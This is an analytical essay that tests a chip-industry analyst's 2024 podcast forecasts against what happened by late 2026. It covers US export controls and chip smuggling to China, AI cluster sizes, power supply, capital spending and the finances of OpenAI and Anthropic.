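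Huawei's Ascend 910B was nearly three times as fast as the H20, which supports him on paper. But the 910B partly reflected what Huawei could get from TSMC rather than what China could make. The H20 also had better software and plenty of memory bandwidth, so for many uses it was probably still better than the best Chinese chip.

The US government then stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring licenses, which left China unable to legally buy any current Nvidia AI chip, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The H200 is about 1.7 times as fast as the average Ascend that Huawei made in 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output. This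 was close to the order Patel had asked for.

Erich Grunewald, who writes about AI chips in the newsletter *The Substrate*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Huawei's chip output that year had about 22 times as much computing power. Slow licensing may partly explain the low number of H200s, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a Chinese government that is trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow. Patel's argument depends on China continuing to buy foreign chips as long as they are better. The trade in smuggled and rented chips shows that Chinese companies mostly want to, but their government has other priorities.

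### Sweeping controls or none

Patel also thought the US was tightening its rules too gradually. He compared chipmaking to a jigsaw puzzle from which the US took a piece or two each year. China saw which pieces were missing and invested in replacing them, so by the time the US took the next ones, China had a domestic industry for the first. He said the US should either cut off everything at once or leave China alone.

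High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best test of this, because the December 2024 rule barred its export to China just after he spoke. Two years later, China still wasn't producing HBM in volume and had no EUV machine of its own. Knowing which piece is missing evidently doesn't make it easy to replace, though Huawei did find slower memory that partly substitutes for HBM.

Gradual tightening also gives suppliers time to ship before controls take effect. In the month before the HBM controls began, Samsung rushed memory to China, which helped keep Huawei supplied through 2025. A sudden ban on HBM would have prevented much of this, even without a ban on everything else.

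Jon Y doubted that any version of the controls could stop China. He thought lithography was less critical than officials believed, because engineers who lack one technology develop others to compensate. The Chinese government had long believed in making its own chips, and both speakers thought the sanctions had strengthened that belief. When the host suggested that SMIC's poor yields were a sign of success, Jon Y replied that success would mean China stopping, and it was not stopping.

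That is a much higher standard than the rules' purpose, which BIS says is to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Restrictions can work by delaying an industry, even if it keeps trying. Heim made this case in ChinaTalk's interview in late 2024, when many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. A leading model then needed about 20,000 chips, and DeepSeek had reportedly bought that many Nvidia A100s before the rules tightened. Heim expected the controls to matter later, when a model might need millions of chips.

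He divided the effect into quality and quantity. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories might be stuck at 7nm while TSMC makes 3nm chips, and since chips improve exponentially, the gap can reach four to six times. China would also have fewer chips, so its labs would run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, leaving them with less data and less money to buy more chips. China's record by 2026 fits this account better than it fits Jon Y's test. Huawei kept raising its output, so China didn't stop, but that output was still tiny next to Nvidia's.

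Congress is now considering equipment controls closer to the blunt approach Patel described. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would cover DUV lithography machines and advanced etching tools, according to Bhakta (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) directs US officials to seek "countrywide controls" from allies that supply equipment, which would end the need to guess what each Chinese factory will make. If allies do not adopt comparable rules within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Act would write the controls into law, so a new administration could not easily change them.

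The MATCH Act depends on countries that don't want it. The Dutch government says it will not let the US dictate its policy on ASML, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 22 April 2026. In November, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Act's link to the annual defense bill had made passage much more likely. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December congressional leaders settled on three chip export bills to attach to the defense bill. The main one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.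 The MATCH Act had not become law by early December.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Patel's firm has since contradicted his claim that little could be smuggled. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, excluding chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, which use about 1.3 kilowatts each including a share of the server's power, there would be more than 1.1 million of them, with slightly more computing power than Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

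The firm gets its figure by tracking where Nvidia's chips are made and where they go, mostly using private data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) provides some public evidence. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Most such gaps are innocent, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach.

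Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $40–50 billion per gigawatt, that is enough for about a quarter of a gigawatt, a sixth of their firm's total. The rest would have to come from earlier years and from routes that these statistics don't cover, including re-exports from the United States, which they believe are the largest source. The average price jumped only in 2026, so Patel may have been more accurate in 2024 than the total suggests.

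Individual cases also suggest that large numbers of chips are involved. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a report that one set of deals moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If each was as fast as an H100, together they had more computing power than a million H20s. He also describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

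Patel's three control points did not cover renting chips abroad. Since November 2023, Chinese-owned companies have needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a non-Chinese company could generally buy the chips, keep them in Malaysia, and legally rent them to Alibaba. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. In an audit, Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of the imported chips, but it later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

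Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. His estimate includes chips that never entered the country, which Chinese companies mostly used legally, while the 1.5 gigawatts covers only restricted chips that physically reached China. Smuggling undermines the chip controls as Patel described them in 2024, and renting chips abroad was a legal way around them.

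BIS moved to close that gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China. It also covers data centers that take on such customers later, and those already serving them have 90 days to get a license. The rule doesn't treat renting as an export in itself, and it exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

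The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million in "total processing performance," a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), so a data center reaches the threshold with about 760 of them. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform 2.6e24 operations in 100 days, less than 0.3% of a 1e27-operation training run.

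Patel opposed this kind of restriction shortly before BIS issued it. He and his colleagues argued that renting sends the profits to American companies, lets the US watch what Chinese labs do and cut them off almost at once, and makes China slightly less eager to use its own chips. They preferred limits like those in the MATCH Act. In 2024, Patel similarly said that Chinese companies should have access to good American chips while the US makes it harder for China to produce its own.

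In its scenarios, Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in 2030.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
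| Strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 | 5 |

Strict limits widen the gap in both columns. The usual objection is that they would also push China to build its own industry faster. Even if they did, and loose limits would have kept growth slow, the gap would be fivefold under both policies. Equipment matters so much because, under strict limits, the speed of Chinese production changes the gap more than threefold.

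### A notable success?

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had been unsure about export controls when he questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about them earlier. He changed his mind during the summer 2026 episode, after Dylan Patel told him that China was getting less than a tenth of the world's new AI computing power. Dwarkesh said the controls would have worked if China was still that far behind when AI began to automate AI research, and he called that outcome "a notable success."

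Dylan Patel agreed only in part. He said American investors were more willing than Chinese ones to bet on startups, so some of the gap would exist without controls. But China's financial system works differently once the country chooses an industry to support. By his account, Chinese chipmakers receive more in subsidies than chipmakers in all other countries combined, which could eventually close the gap.

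Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, had offered evidence for the financial explanation in the same interview as Heim. In 2024, renting a GPU reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which would be odd if chips were scarce. Apart from ByteDance, the large Chinese technology companies had not steadily increased their spending on AI infrastructure as Google and Microsoft had. Miller thought they might doubt that there was enough demand, fear that a chatbot would say something politically sensitive, or still be wary after the government's crackdown on their industry a few years earlier.

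Weak investment probably held China back in 2024. It explains less of the gap in 2026, when Chinese companies were spending billions of dollars on smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. They could afford more computing power than they could legally buy at home.

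## Forecasts of cluster size, power and spending

American companies faced no legal limit on the chips they could buy, so Patel's forecasts for them depended mostly on power and money. In October 2024 he gave dates for most of these forecasts, and most of those dates have now passed.

| Forecast in October 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025, the largest cluster has 300,000–500,000 new GPUs, equal to about a million H100s, possibly across several sites | The largest single site equaled about 470,000 H100s. Four sites serving OpenAI equaled about 980,000 together |
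| A single site reaches a gigawatt in 2026 | Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.04 gigawatts for its servers by November 2026 |
| Microsoft's linked sites pass 2–3 gigawatts in 2026 | About 2.1 gigawatts, including an Oracle site that OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI raises $50–100 billion in late 2024 or early 2025 | $40 billion in March 2025, then $122 billion in March 2026 |
| Data center construction passes $1 trillion by the end of the decade | Four companies' capital spending since the start of 2024 passed $1 trillion in 2026 |

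### How large the clusters became

If a cluster means one site, Patel's million-chip cluster came about six months late. Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would be the first site to pass a million H100-equivalents, in July 2026. But Patel had said that his cluster might be several sites joined by fiber. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using three large Microsoft sites and one of Oracle's, and Epoch AI's estimates for them add up to almost exactly the number he forecast, so by that measure the chips arrived on time. However, there is no public evidence that OpenAI ever used all of them on one model.

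Patel had only indirect evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI knew how to train a model across multiple sites. Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies, and permits showed crews digging between some of its data centers. He believed the company was connecting five regions. When the host asked whether training across sites would waste 20% or 50% of the computing power, he had no answer and said, "This is where you need the secrets." By the summer of 2026, he was citing the difficulty of multi-site training as one reason labs used only a fraction of their chips for any one run.

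He was further off on the rate of growth. In 2024 he expected the first year's tenfold jump to repeat, and told the host to "do that again." Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the record grows about 11-fold in two years, compared with the 100-fold he expected.

The gigawatt forecast was narrowly right, but Patel had expected Microsoft to build the first gigawatt site, and Amazon did. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas third, at 824. These figures cover only power for the servers, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With cooling and other equipment, Colossus 2 would also be well over a gigawatt.

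The estimate for Microsoft's linked sites is rougher because it applies Abilene's power-to-computing ratio to every site. This probably understates their total power, since older chips need more power for the same work.

### Why builders pay almost any price for power

Patel estimated that servers make up about 80% of the cost of owning an AI cluster over several years, with 10% for the building and 10% for electricity. By his figures, an H100 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, so its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. He later put the full cost of running an H100 at $1.40 an hour, so electricity would account for 8% of it, close to his 10% estimate.

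Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost by only about a tenth. Leaving chips idle would add much more. The host had wondered about running clusters on solar power and switching them off at night. If the chips stood idle for eight hours a day, each hour of computing would cost about 45% more, because the owner would still be paying for the servers and the building. A gigawatt of computing rents for $10–15 billion a year, so each month spent waiting for power also costs around $1 billion.

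This explains some strange building decisions. To start its first Memphis cluster quickly, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought in 14 mobile gas generators of the kind used after natural disasters, added Tesla batteries, and took whatever power the grid could supply. In Texas, the cloud company CoreWeave was converting Bitcoin mines beside a 300-megawatt gas plant. Patel estimated that the inefficient old buildings would deliver only 180–200 megawatts to the chips, compared with about 270 in a modern data center, but the sites were still worth using because the power was already there. Patel also expected Microsoft and Google to give up their climate pledges as the race intensified.

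Patel thought the United States had enough electricity overall, since data centers used only 4–5% of it in 2024. The hard part was delivering a gigawatt to one place. That takes substations and transformers, and their makers were used to flat demand. Patel thought that if demand suddenly tripled, the makers might produce 50% more in the first year and the full amount in the second. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcast's website, adds that data centers had for two decades taken over power infrastructure left behind by American factories. Suppliers now have to build new equipment.

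By March 2026 Patel was confident that the US could supply enough power for AI. One part of his second episode is titled "Scaling power in the US will not be a problem." He expected the country to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity that year. Google was already paying deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

His forecasts have since weakened the national argument. In the summer he expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with 70% of current additions going to the United States. If that share held, the country would add about 105 gigawatts in three years. Average American electricity use is roughly 480 gigawatts, so running the new AI servers at full capacity would raise it by more than a fifth. At that scale the country would need new power plants as well as better delivery.

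Builders also need workers and permission. *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best with Patel, describes electricians' wages doubling and companies running diesel truck engines for emergency power. In the summer of 2026, Patel said that New York was banning data centers, Texas had moratoriums, and Ohio politicians wanted developers to pay the property taxes of everyone nearby. He was speaking loosely, but he now counted local opposition among the main things that could slow construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The cut was only 3% of its budget, so power and construction problems have delayed projects but not yet stopped growth.

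### Could one model use 1e30 operations?

Patel's most ambitious forecast was that 1e30 FLOP was "very possible in 2028 or 2029." A gigawatt runs about 500,000 GB200 GPUs. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, those GPUs would perform 7.9e27 operations in six months (500,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 1.58e7 seconds). Reaching 1e30 in that time would take about 127 gigawatts, more than four times what Patel expected the world to add in 2026.

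Shorter number formats and more efficient chips could bring this down. Halving the length of the numbers a chip processes makes it about twice as fast, but shorter numbers are less precise and make training harder to keep stable. Newer chips also do more work per watt, and Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, put the improvement in the latest generation at three to five times.

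| Chips and precision | Gigawatts needed for 1e30 FLOP in six months |
|---|---|
| GB200, 16-bit | 127 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 63 |
| Chips three times as efficient, 8-bit | 21 |
| Chips three times as efficient, 4-bit | 11 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because some of the advertised efficiency gains already come from using shorter numbers. Even 21 gigawatts is about four times what OpenAI expected to have in total at the end of 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $1 trillion, while Patel guessed "multi-hundred billion dollars." Epoch AI projects that the most powerful single site at the start of 2028 will be Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. It would equal 3.7 million H100s and, in six months at 16-bit precision, would perform 2.3e28 operations, about 2% of the target.

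Patel qualified the claim during the conversation, saying he did not expect pre-training, the first pass of training on text, to reach 1e30. He meant the total for everything that goes into a model, including later training, synthetic data and some of the computing used to run it. Epoch AI had estimated in August 2024 that training runs of about 2e29, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. The episode's description used the same multiple. Patel's figure was five times as high, and his date was a year or two earlier.

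Actual training runs are still far smaller. Patel said in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic had pre-trained Mythos, then its most capable model, on less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At the GB200's speed, that would be at most 5e26 operations in 16-bit precision or 1e27 in 8-bit. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's chips. The leading labs do not publish their totals, but the largest public estimate in 2025 was Epoch AI's figure of about 5e26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, so Mythos's training run may have set a record without being much larger.

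The host said in the same episode that computing power at the leading labs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If training runs grew that fast from between 5e26 and 1e27 in early 2026, they would reach between 1.3e29 and 6e29 by the start of 2030. That range includes Epoch AI's estimate but is below Patel's.

The runs are so small partly because labs use most of their chips for other things. Patel said labs use about half their computing power for research experiments, 40% for serving customers, and only 10% for developing the models they release. The host calculated that a leading lab could have 54 gigawatts by the end of 2028 if its power kept tripling, which Patel thought very aggressive. A tenth of that would be about 5 gigawatts, too little to reach 1e30 in six months under any row of the table. Research and development together would have 32 gigawatts, enough with efficient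 chips and 8-bit numbers. So 1e30 remains possible in 2029 if the total counts nearly all the work behind a model, but nobody outside the lab could check that total.

### Does revenue matter?

The host asked how much the AI industry would have to earn by 2025 to keep growing. Patel said it didn't matter, and Jon Y disagreed.

Patel mainly argued that revenue lags spending, because a company has to buy the chips, train a model and release it before earning money from it. Revenue in 2025 and 2026 therefore had to justify the roughly $10 billion that Microsoft and OpenAI had spent in 2023 and early 2024, not the much larger sums they were about to spend. GPT-4 had cost about $500 million to train and had already brought in billions. Companies could also limit their risk by first securing buildings and power, which are cheap compared with chips, and then canceling the chips if AI fell short of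 expectations.

He compared the executives' thinking to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because unbelievers have far more to lose if they are wrong. A company that spends too much on AI loses money, but one that holds back while a rival succeeds could lose everything. This reasoning explains why the executives kept spending, but it would justify almost any budget. In practice, investors and lenders have to set the limit.

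Jon Y said TSMC would have to commit to factories for 2026 and 2027, and would want to see substantial revenue by 2024 or 2025. He thought AI needed to become a business the size of smartphones. The host pointed out that each new GPT had needed about 100 times the investment of the last, so revenue would have to grow exponentially too. Jon Y thought everything depended on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. If it failed to amaze people, he said, "this is all void." He also warned that a crash could scare investors away for decades, as had happened with optical technology after the dot-com bubble.

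OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Some objected so strongly to losing the older GPT-4o that the company brought it back. In *GPT-5, NVIDIA, Intel, Meta, Apple*, recorded that month, Patel, Price-Wright and colleagues (2025) discussed a shift toward cheaper models. By Jon Y's test, the spending should then have collapsed.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft instead nearly doubled their capital spending, from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That makes over $1.15 trillion in less than three years, although some of it paid for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Patel put AI spending by all companies at just over $1 trillion in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a similar figure from the research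 firm TrendForce, which expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026.

OpenAI's fundraising also differed from Patel's forecast. He expected the company to show investors an astonishing model and raise $50–100 billion within months. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) records $6.6 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion the following March, both before GPT-5 came out. The $122 billion round came a year after his deadline, and $110 billion of it was from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power or chips, so some of their money will come back to them as sales. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) notes that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

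Revenue mattered a great deal between those two rounds. OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $16 billion, agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle. In a September 2025 interview reposted by The Singju Post, Patel asked how OpenAI could pay. He said later that other suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money, and that shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell sharply. The suppliers came back once OpenAI had raised more. Investors were willing to pay years before the revenue arrived, as Patel had said, but only as long as they believed it would arrive.

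Some of the revenue has arrived. Patel said Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter of 2026 and was earning as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt of computing, which cost it $10–15 million. Older chips have also held their value. By March 2026 some labs were renting H100s for $2.40 an hour on contracts of two to three years, up from $2.15 for a six-month deal in 2024. Better models had made each chip more useful, and new chips were scarce. Patel had expected in 2024 that the price of computing would keep falling, and some skeptics later argued that a GPU would be nearly worthless after three years.

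OpenAI is in a worse position. Patel thought it might turn a profit in the third quarter of 2026, but it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below plan. The company was having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round, although it reportedly still had $130 billion on its balance sheet. It now wants employees to focus on short-term revenue, according to *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026). A disappointing model did eventually hurt OpenAI, but it was GPT-6.2, and many of the customers could switch to competitors. Anthropic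 raised $81 billion on the stock market in November.

Patel also offered the reassurance in 2024 that very profitable companies were paying for the boom with their own cash. He contrasted this with the dot-com bubble, which was financed by debt. Private investors were putting $55–60 billion a year into AI in 2024, well below the $150 billion a year he remembered from the 1990s. In early 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion, which together exceeded the 1990s figure before adjusting for inflation.

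Patel said that by the summer of 2026 the largest cloud companies were spending everything they earned on construction and borrowing more. His firm projects $11 trillion of spending from 2024 to 2029, including power plants and chip factories, with more than $5 trillion of it borrowed. Meta was paying 5–6% interest, and he thought it would willingly pay 8%. That would make borrowing more expensive for banks, home buyers and indebted governments, and he expected some poor countries to default.

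The labs' customers will have to cover much of this debt. Patel expected the labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027 and the whole industry to spend about $2 trillion. At 6%, interest on $5 trillion would be $300 billion a year, six times OpenAI's annual revenue in November 2026.
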